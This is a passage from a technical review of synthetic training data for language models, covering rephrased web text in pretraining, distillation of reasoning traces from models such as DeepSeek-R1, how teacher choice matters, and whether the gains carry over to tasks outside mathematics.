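Measuring loss on human text avoids the problem of format, because a student gets no credit for having practiced questions and answers. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models this way, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, all on a design based on Llama 3. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text, including novels, court opinions and patents. For each mixture of natural and synthetic text, they fitted the curve

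L(D) = B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, B and β describe how quickly more text helps, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. Curves fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbook-style text alone was much worse, and a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%.

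A mixture of synthetic and plain web text can beat either one alone because each makes up for something the other lacks. Kang and colleagues found that the synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words, so a student trained only on it would see some words common in the test texts too rarely. They also found that similarity in word frequency to the test texts doesn't explain the gain. The plain web text was closer to the test texts by this measure than the synthetic text was, yet the mixtures reached a lower loss than the web text alone.

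Much of the 5-to-10-fold speed-up may come from cleaning the text, because the web data in these experiments was an unfiltered crawl and the encyclopedia-style prompt cleaned it as well as rewording it. The 12-fold difference between the 2019 and 2025 web corpora in the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's site suggests that better selection of web pages can bring gains of similar size without any synthetic text. Kang and colleagues did not measure the speed-up against a well-filtered baseline.

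They tested teacher size with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Text from the 8-billion-parameter teacher was consistently better than text from the smallest one. The largest teacher's questions and answers were no better than those of the 8-billion-parameter teacher, and its encyclopedia-style text was consistently worse. This brief test used one student size, 5 billion training tokens and at most 20% synthetic text, so it could have missed a small advantage. Like the benchmark results of Niklaus and colleagues, it suggests that larger teachers stop helping beyond a certain size, although here the plateau begins at a larger teacher.

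### Larger students and scarce text

If synthetic text helps only weak students, it cannot explain much of the progress at the frontier. Kang and colleagues concluded that synthetic text looks less favorable for larger models. They trained students with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each and relied on a fitted curve for predictions up to 400 billion parameters. The advantage of adding textbooks shrank as the students grew, and mixtures with two-thirds rephrased text fell slightly behind those with one-third.

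*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers assumed that developers will have plenty of computation but little new text, so they trained a 300-million-parameter student model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. The best such model reached a loss of 3.55 on held-out web text. Training with 32 rephrased versions of each document, written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, lowered the loss to 3.41.

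To express this as a saving in data, they used an earlier estimate of how loss falls with the amount of real text, 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89. Solving it for D at both losses gives the ratio

[(3.55 − 1.89)/(3.41 − 1.89)]^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47,

which matches their figure of 1.48 apart from rounding. The rephrased versions were worth about as much as having 48% more web text.

Kim and colleagues did better by joining the teacher's output into very long documents, which they call megadocs. One method places all the rephrased versions of a page end to end, followed by the original. This raised the saving to 1.64. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. They suggest that recovering a detailed page from looser versions of it is harder and more instructive than the reverse, as with the reversed chess games in Finzi and colleagues' experiments. The other method splits the page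 into pieces, and at each break the teacher writes the reasoning that leads to the next piece. This raised the saving to 1.80.

They then repeated the experiment with students of 1.5 billion parameters. For all three methods, the improvement in loss was larger than before, by at least 0.06. Computing limits kept them from tuning the larger students fully, and they expect better tuning would have widened the difference.

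The two studies probably disagree because they differed in how much new web text was available and how long the students trained. Kang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student had about 17 training tokens per parameter, and the synthetic text in its mixtures replaced web text it had not yet seen. Kim and colleagues' larger student had only one distinct web token for every 7.5 parameters. A large network can soon memorize so little text, after which repeating it teaches almost nothing, so a new wording is more valuable. Kang and colleagues also held the number of tokens fixed, while Kim and colleagues allowed as much training as would help, and their best megadoc runs lasted about five times as long as their best runs with simple rephrasing.

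In the 72 runs with different random seeds, Niklaus and colleagues compared FineWeb-HQ alone with a half-and-half mixture of FineWeb-HQ and SmolLM2's tables, both at 21 billion tokens. The mixture added 4.71 points for students with 500 million parameters, 5.16 at 1.7 billion, 5.22 at 2.9 billion and 5.23 at 6.2 billion, so the gain did not shrink with size, at least on these benchmarks. The smallest students trained with tables averaged 14.30, while the largest trained without them averaged 13.38 and needed about twelve times the computation per token. The comparison gives the tables an advantage, since 21 billion tokens is very little for a model with 6.2 billion parameters and the tests favor question-and-answer text, but an effect this large is unlikely to be noise.

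Kim and colleagues think their result suggests that rephrasing does more than distill a stronger model, because a more capable student should gain less if it were only catching up with its teacher. This argument is somewhat persuasive for simple rephrasing. It is weaker for the inserted reasoning, where they are more concerned about distillation themselves, and even their larger student remained far behind a teacher trained on vastly more text.

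### Tasks the synthetic text did not imitate

Yu and Xiong (2026) offer better evidence on breadth in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Their method, SynPro, also starts from a small stock of web text, about a tenth of the ideal amount for the student's size. A 1-billion-parameter teacher rewords each page and turns it into other forms, mostly questions and answers. They use reinforcement learning to train the teacher to write well, stay faithful to the page and produce text the current student can still learn from. Whenever the student stops improving, they update the teacher and have it write a new batch.

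Students with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 55.8% over nine benchmarks when trained with SynPro, compared with 51.7% when the web text was simply repeated. A student trained for equally long on fresh, unrepeated web text averaged 55.6%. Yu and Xiong estimate that matching the SynPro student would take 57.4 billion tokens of unrepeated web text, 3.7 times the 15.5 billion needed to match the student trained by repetition.

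The student also did better on tests that look nothing like the synthetic questions. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 35.8% with repetition to 40.1% with synthetic data. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, it rose from 63% to 73%. Loss fell on three collections of held-out text, including from 2.855 to 2.771 on text from the same source as the training data and from 2.923 to 2.772 on the Pile, a more varied collection. Practice with a test format cannot explain lower loss on ordinary documents, so at least part of the gain was general.

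Repeated data is a weak baseline, however, and the SynPro student showed the familiar imbalance when compared with one trained on fresh web text. It scored higher on CommonsenseQA (45.9% against 40.6%) and the harder half of ARC (41.5% against 38.1%) but lower on HellaSwag (49.2% against 52.6%) and PIQA (69.1% against 71.0%). The reward for useful text may contribute to this imbalance because it favors text that the student predicts better after some training on FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks. This would steer the teacher towards text resembling those tasks.

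Yu and Xiong also tried the method without having a stronger model write the synthetic text. They fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter student that had trained only on the repeated web text, and used it to write the text instead. A new student trained on its output kept 86% of the improvement over repetition. Stronger models still scored the writing and supplied the labels for checking whether answers were faithful to the page.

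In SynPro, reinforcement learning raised the share of the teacher's question-and-answer outputs that were faithful to the source from 34.8% to 96.1%. Training the teacher without the faithfulness reward removed more than half of the benefit over repetition. This seems to conflict with the success of SmolLM2's word problems, which contained many errors. Errors may do more harm when a student is trained on the same synthetic text many times, as in SynPro, but neither study tested this.

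### Why a small teacher may be enough

Rewriting a web page is not very hard, because the facts are already on the page and the teacher only has to reorganize them. Even the word-problem prompt required no more than several steps of "basic arithmetic". The ability to prove theorems does not help with these tasks, so the benefit of a larger teacher would be expected to plateau. The plateau shows that developers do not need a frontier model to benefit from rephrasing, but it does not rule out that a frontier model would produce better text on difficult tasks.

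In Niklaus and colleagues' experiment, the 1.2-billion-parameter students' scores on GSM8K rose with every increase in the size of the teacher. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and it was the one test where the teacher had to work something out. The scores were 10.60, 12.36, 13.51, 13.96 and 14.30, from the smallest teacher to the largest. Measured from the DCLM baseline of 10.87, the 27-billion-parameter teacher gave more than twice the gain of the 1-billion-parameter one. The overall average stayed flat because SQuAD scores fell from 53.81 with the 1-billion-parameter teacher to 42.08 with the largest. Without SQuAD, the plain average of the other eleven tests is 11.1 for the 1-billion-parameter teacher and between 11.2 and 11.4 for the three larger ones. These differences are small and come from single runs.

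The threshold also varied with the difficulty of the prompt. With REWIRE's prompt, which has the teacher analyze a draft, plan improvements and then rewrite it, the score rose from 13.73 with a 1-billion-parameter teacher to 14.58 with a 4-billion-parameter one, then leveled off. Kim and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which already trained Llama models were trained further on a small set of articles and then answered questions about them. Articles rephrased by a 1-billion-parameter teacher were of no real use. Those from an 8-billion-parameter teacher helped, and those from a 70-billion-parameter teacher were not much better.

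The student models also limit what these comparisons can show. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens can barely do grade-school arithmetic, so it would not show the benefit of a teacher that solves competition problems. The largest teachers in the controlled comparisons had 27 and 70 billion parameters, well short of the best models now in use. Bubeck, by contrast, described a curriculum on complex topics that raw web text covers poorly. A fair test of that claim would compare strong and weak teachers on material that the weak one gets wrong, with students large enough to learn it.

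## Step-by-step solutions from stronger models

A reasoning trace is the written work a model produces before its final answer. Solving a hard problem takes more skill than rewriting a web page, so traces are a better test of whether the teacher model's strength matters. Fine-tuning on traces has produced very large and sudden gains in already trained models, especially in competition mathematics. The size of the gain depends heavily on what the student model learned in pretraining, and the strongest available teacher has often not been the best one.

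### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

In the best-known case, the teacher had learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code and logic, but no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the right result in the right format. This training produced R1-Zero and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

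However, R1-Zero had probably seen some traces before. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to the base model's pretraining data, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it applied the same reinforcement learning method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce some of this behavior without traces from an earlier reasoning model, although the result was far weaker than R1-Zero's.

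R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek fixed most of this with further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which produced R1. It then used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

DeepSeek did not publish the students' scores from before this training. The first row below is from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the model that DeepSeek used as its 32-billion-parameter student. The other rows are DeepSeek's scores. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

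| Student | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1's samples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1's samples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
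| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1's samples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1's samples | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | R1's samples | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

By this rough measure, R1's samples added about 46 points on AIME, 10 on MATH-500 and 13 on GPQA Diamond. The starting score on AIME is uncertain. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) averaged 16 attempts per problem and measured the same Qwen model's score at 16.5%, which would make the gain larger.

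The second and third rows compare two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on it for more than 10,000 steps, and it still finished 25.6 points behind the distilled version on AIME and 17 behind on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with a general 7-billion-parameter model had brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The comparison leaves out the compute used to develop the teacher. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. One run also doesn't establish the most that reinforcement learning could achieve at this size. The result shows that once a strong teacher exists, training on its text can give other models much of what it learned, even models from other developers.

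Part of the gain comes from the extra computation that goes into longer answers. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o, which does not write long traces, averaged 711 tokens in total. But more tokens are not enough by themselves. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers, GPT-4o's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model also has to use the extra tokens to check its work and abandon bad approaches, and R1's traces contain many examples of both.

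### When a thousand examples are enough

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few traces were needed. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model answer them. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's scores rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond.

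Training on all 59,000 traces gave a score of 53.3% on AIME, which was not clearly better. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. Training on 1,000 randomly selected traces gave 36.7%, which suggests that the choice of questions mattered.

Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled the length of the model's reasoning. They cut it off at a limit or, when the model was about to stop, added the word "Wait" to keep it going. This raised the AIME score to 56.7%, and the score increased with the number of tokens allowed. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that had never trained on traces, and attributed it mainly to the forced cut-offs. The pattern is therefore not evidence of what the model learned from the traces, but the jump from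 26.7% to 50.0% did not depend on length control.

Ye and colleagues used even fewer examples. They started with tens of millions of problems, kept 817 that strong reasoning models often failed, and paired them with carefully chosen solutions written by people and models. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, and its average over ten tests from 49.9% to 72.8%. Training the original model instead on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, lowered the average to 32.3%.

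In another test, Ye and colleagues varied only the problems and had R1 write all the solutions. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave a score on AIME 2024 about 16 points higher than training on 500 easy ones. The researchers attribute the gain to difficulty, but past AIME problems also resemble the test more closely. The same training set also gave the best score on MATH-500, 91.2%, so resemblance probably does not explain the whole gain.

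### Elicitation or new ability

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues similarly argue that the number of examples needed depends on what the model already knows, not on how hard the problems are. Their best evidence comes from training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. They say it has the same architecture and number of parameters as its successor, Qwen2.5, but worse pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5.

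The older model ended up 47 points behind the newer one on AIME, even though both had the same network design and were fine-tuned on the same traces. Its earlier training held it back, and a small set of traces could not make up for that. Ye and colleagues do not give the older model's scores before fine-tuning, so how much it gained is unknown.

Researchers usually distinguish elicitation from new ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. If fine-tuning only makes a rare success common, pass@1 will rise a lot and pass@256 will hardly change. A rise in pass@256 as well means the student is solving problems that it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

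*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version distilled from R1 kept scoring well above the original as the number of attempts increased, which the paper takes as evidence that R1's traces added new ways of reasoning. Reinforcement learning without a teacher did not expand the range of problems the model could solve, though this finding remains disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies on both sides, including one in which longer, carefully controlled training did expand that range.

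*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) agrees that distillation from R1 raised the ceiling but attributes this to new knowledge rather than new patterns of reasoning. It compared DeepSeek's distilled model with a student trained only on the teacher's answers to questions that the base model already got right in some attempts. But excluding the questions the base model never solved also removes the hardest examples, which may be the ones that teach new methods.

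Pass@k can also make the original model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A high pass@256 before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

A cleaner experiment, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), separates knowledge from skill from the start. It first trained students to recall some facts and combine them in simple chains. One teacher could recall additional facts but solved only 0.6% of problems with branching structure, while another solved all of those problems but could recall none of the additional facts. The students learned the skill but not the additional facts. On-policy distillation can only strengthen what the student already produces occasionally, so the result may not apply to training on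 written traces.

Which explanation fits better probably depends on the number of examples. A gain of 40 points from about 800 solutions must be mostly elicitation, as with the single calculus problem in Thinking Machines' experiment. Larger sets have a greater effect. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 with 800,000 samples, compared with 50% to 57% with about a thousand, although the samples came from different teachers.

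Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasingly large public sets of traces. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 8.0% on AIME 2025 before this training. The trained models scored 12.7% with 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000, 38.7% with about a million and 53.3% with 1.2 million. Better questions and a change of teacher account for part of this rise. They set aside AIME 2025, among other tests, while designing the last dataset, which makes leaked or overfitted questions a less likely explanation. The student's score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, fell slightly.

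### Which teachers work best

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, usually fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. In one, they kept the mathematics questions fixed and varied the teacher, the model that wrote the step-by-step solutions. Students averaged 44.2% over eight tests when trained on solutions from QwQ-32B, 41.6% with R1 and 30.6% with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The ranking was the same for code questions. Yet R1 outscored QwQ-32B on several tests, with a lead of 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance questions. QwQ-32B's solutions may have been easier to learn from because it belongs to the same model family as the student.

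It was already known that a better problem solver is not necessarily a better teacher. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (2024) introduced AgoraBench, a standard test of how well models produce training data, and found that problem-solving ability was not the main factor in the quality of the data.

The correctness of the traces also mattered less than one might expect, at least for long traces. When Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to verify the mathematics answers and kept those that passed, students trained on them averaged 40.0%, compared with 41.6% for students trained on a random selection of the same size. Only 53.6% of the solutions in Muennighoff and colleagues' set of 1,000 were correct. A student can learn how to set up and check a problem from an attempt that ends in the wrong answer, and strict filtering tends to remove the hardest questions.

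How a solution is organized seems to matter more. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades by how clearly they explained and checked each step. Models trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the worst. Models trained on better solutions also wrote longer answers, which may explain part of the difference.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked at the size of the student. They fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged five mathematics tests. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the short ones. In a separate comparison, the small teacher had 3 billion parameters and the large one 72 billion. These are the results for the Qwen students:

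| Student | Short traces | Long traces | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long traces hurt the three smallest students and helped the three largest. The large teacher was clearly better for students with at least 7 billion parameters, which is some of the best evidence that a teacher's strength can matter. Rephrasing showed no such pattern. Results were much the same for Llama students, though the large teacher's advantage for the 8-billion-parameter one was only half a point. Mixing one long trace with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student to 45.9%, better than either kind alone.

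These scores do not show whether the students improved. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) re-examined such comparisons and also measured the students before training. In most configurations, distillation made them worse. Short traces may have looked better for small students partly because they reduced performance less.

Small students can sometimes learn from long traces too. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 83.9% on MATH-500, but it trained on about a hundred times as many examples as Li and colleagues used, and its pretraining had specialized in mathematics. Li and colleagues also found a smaller penalty for a mathematics model of that size. *Olmo 3* (2025), which reports on a fully open model family, describes fine-tuning on traces as especially effective for smaller models. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning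 model scored 94.4% on the MATH test after this stage and 95.1% after all later training, though scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement.

Work from 2026 has focused on how well the teacher suits the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tried many pairings and found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter student, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher was a poor match for a 14-billion-parameter student. Teachers from distant model families often gave worse results, but neither size nor family reliably predicted the outcome.

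*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) attributes such failures to compounding errors, a problem that is worse in long traces. If a student departs from its teacher's way of writing once every 1,000 tokens, a 700-token solution will usually contain at most one departure, but an 8,800-token trace will contain about nine. The study therefore has the teacher write several correct solutions and uses the student's probabilities to choose among them.

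*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses the same idea as a quick way to choose a teacher. Each candidate rewords a sample of problems, and the developer measures the student's loss on the rewordings. The teachers whose rewordings gave the lowest loss trained the best students. A recent teacher's writing is likely to be less familiar to an older model than to a new one, so this result suggests that the two may need different teachers.

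### When more solutions stop helping

A developer with a good teacher model can have it solve the same questions repeatedly. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, tested how much this helps by keeping the questions and the teacher fixed and training students on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 correct solutions per question. They used 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions.

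Their explanation treats the questions and the teacher as a fixed stock of skills and facts. If a given item appears in a solution with probability q, the chance that r solutions all miss it is (1 − q)^r. An item that turns up in one solution out of five will be missing from a set of eight only 17% of the time. One that turns up in one out of a hundred will be missing 92% of the time, and still 72% of the time with 32 solutions. The common items run out quickly and the rare ones appear slowly. If rarity follows a power law, the student's accuracy is approximately

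P(r) = P∞ − A/r^α,

where P∞ is the best score that this teacher and these questions can give, and A and α are fitted constants. Guo and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 16 solutions, and it predicted the result for 32 for every teacher and student they tried.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.3% in mathematics after training on one solution per question and 38.6% after training on 32. Adding a second solution per question raised the score by 2.5 points, while the last 16 raised it by 1.9 in total, or about 0.12 each.

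A stronger teacher raised the limit. Trained on 32 solutions per question, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 42.4% in mathematics when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the solutions and 33.8% when the weaker Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did. This is compatible with QwQ-32B's advantage over R1. Both are strong reasoning models, so a teacher's fit with the student can outweigh the difference in ability. The gap in ability between DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was larger.

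Guo and colleagues then kept the number of training examples equal and varied the number of questions. In mathematics, a quarter of the questions with four solutions each did as well as all the questions with one each. At about 14,700 examples, all 1,833 questions with eight solutions each did better than 458 questions with 32 each. In physics, using more questions gave better results at every dataset size. For the same number of examples, new questions that the teacher wrote based on the old ones were less useful than further solutions to the originals. Changing the sampling temperature, repairing faulty traces or prompting the teacher with different personas gave no consistent improvement.

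Guha and colleagues, however, found that sixteen solutions per question worked about as well as one in science, with 31,600 examples in both cases. The sixteen-solution set still had nearly 2,000 different questions, more than Guo and colleagues had in their full mathematics set. Repeating questions may hurt only when there are a few hundred or fewer, or when new questions would cover different material.

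New questions from a teacher can be more useful when they target the student's weaknesses. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) repeatedly measured how uncertain a student was about its answers and had the teacher write new problems modeled on those it was most uncertain about. On four reasoning datasets with four different students, this worked better than a fixed set with the same number of generated examples. The teacher wrote harder problems when it was given harder examples. Kessler and colleagues did not compare their method with collecting more real questions, the option that worked best for Guo and colleagues.

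## Telling a broad gain from a narrow one

The largest gains from reasoning traces came on mathematics tests, and those scores alone cannot show whether the students improved at reasoning in general or only at mathematics. In some experiments, students trained only on a teacher's mathematics solutions also improved at science and programming, while in others they got worse at simple tasks such as following instructions. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in training time, the amount of training text and the students' initial ability.

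### Distance from the training data

Suppose a student model has trained on a teacher model's solutions to math competition problems. One could test it on anything from near copies of those problems to tasks that have little in common with them.

| Distance | Example | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, reworded | A training problem with new names and numbers | The student learned more than the exact wording |
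| Same subject | New competition problems | It can apply the methods to unseen problems |
| Other subjects | Graduate science questions, programming contests | Something in the solutions helps outside mathematics |
| Other formats | Obeying a word limit, answering questions in a conversation | The benefit doesn't depend on a hard question with a single answer |
| Long practical tasks | Repairing a fault in a large software project | The ability holds up over many dependent steps |

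A gain is broad only if it extends to other subjects and other formats, and these two need separate tests. GPQA Diamond tests science instead of mathematics, but it still asks hard questions with one checkable answer each. A student model could improve on it just by checking its work more often.

An average score can hide whether a gain is broad or narrow. Suppose two hypothetical student models both gain 20 points in mathematics, but outside mathematics the first gains 2 points and the second gains 12. On a set of eight mathematics tests and two others, the first model's average gain is (8 × 20 + 2 × 2)/10 = 16.4 points, and the second's is (8 × 20 + 2 × 12)/10 = 18.4. That 2-point gap could easily be mistaken for noise. If mathematics instead counts as one of five equally weighted subjects, the averages are 5.6 and 13.6. Dividing the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics gives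 0.1 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, however many mathematics tests the set contains. Even this ratio can mislead if a single test accounts for most of the gain outside mathematics, as SQuAD did for the average gain from rewritten web text.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The training text came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online and covered a wide range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

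The students did not improve on tests of exam knowledge, programming or factual recall, and sometimes got worse. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 17% to 10%. But it did learn ChatGPT's style, including when to use a list. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did too only 13% of the time before training, and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched about as often. Raters without special knowledge often missed the errors in the student's confident, well-organized answers.

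A narrow gain was much easier to get. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score on that test from 17% to 22% and the 13-billion-parameter student's from 20% to 27%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Part of the gain may come from practice with the test's terse format.

Developers still use distillation for narrow purposes. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, a November 2026 report from a company that sells training services, describes a student model that answered in Thai when asked for Lao, a closely related language. After training on Lao translation, the student reached 93% of its teacher's score "with Thai intact". The developer did not need the student to improve at anything else, so the most useful extra test was whether training had damaged its other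 abilities. Thai was an obvious one to check because the student had been confusing it with Lao.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little or nothing to a model's knowledge or capabilities. Later work has overturned this for problem-solving, most clearly with the students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 2023 students made only one pass through their training text, which was mostly ordinary chat with few long worked solutions. The finding about facts has held up better, since a student cannot learn facts from traces that leave them out. The warning about raters still applies.

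Gudibande and colleagues thought broad imitation would take a very large and varied dataset, much closer to the scale of pretraining, and doubted that this was feasible. FinePhrase, the public set of rewritten web pages, has more than 3,000 times as many tokens as their largest training set, but its benefits were uneven across tests.

### Mathematics training and other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published reasoning models. Gains in models trained with reinforcement learning usually carried over to other tasks. Models fine-tuned on written solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. The published models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison.

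The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy trained on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The other trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

| Test | Before training | Teacher's solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
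| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a transferability index. For each group of tests g, they average the relative gains,

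ΔR_g = average of (new score − old score)/old score,

and divide by the relative gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g/ΔR_math.

A positive index means scores in the group improved along with those in mathematics. On the last four tests in the table, classed as non-reasoning, the index was −41.2 for the model trained on the teacher's solutions and +29.3 for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

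Because the index uses relative gains, a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. ACPBench, the planning test, rose from 10.7 to 68.6, a relative gain of 541%. Applying the formula to the scores for the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine) gives an index of about 86 for the teacher's solutions and 84 for reinforcement learning, although the published values are 68.6 and 79.6. Without ACPBench, the values fall to about −1 and 15. In absolute points, the average gain on the remaining three tests was 9.5 with reinforcement learning but only 0.9 with the teacher's solutions, which by this measure produced almost no net gain outside mathematics and planning.

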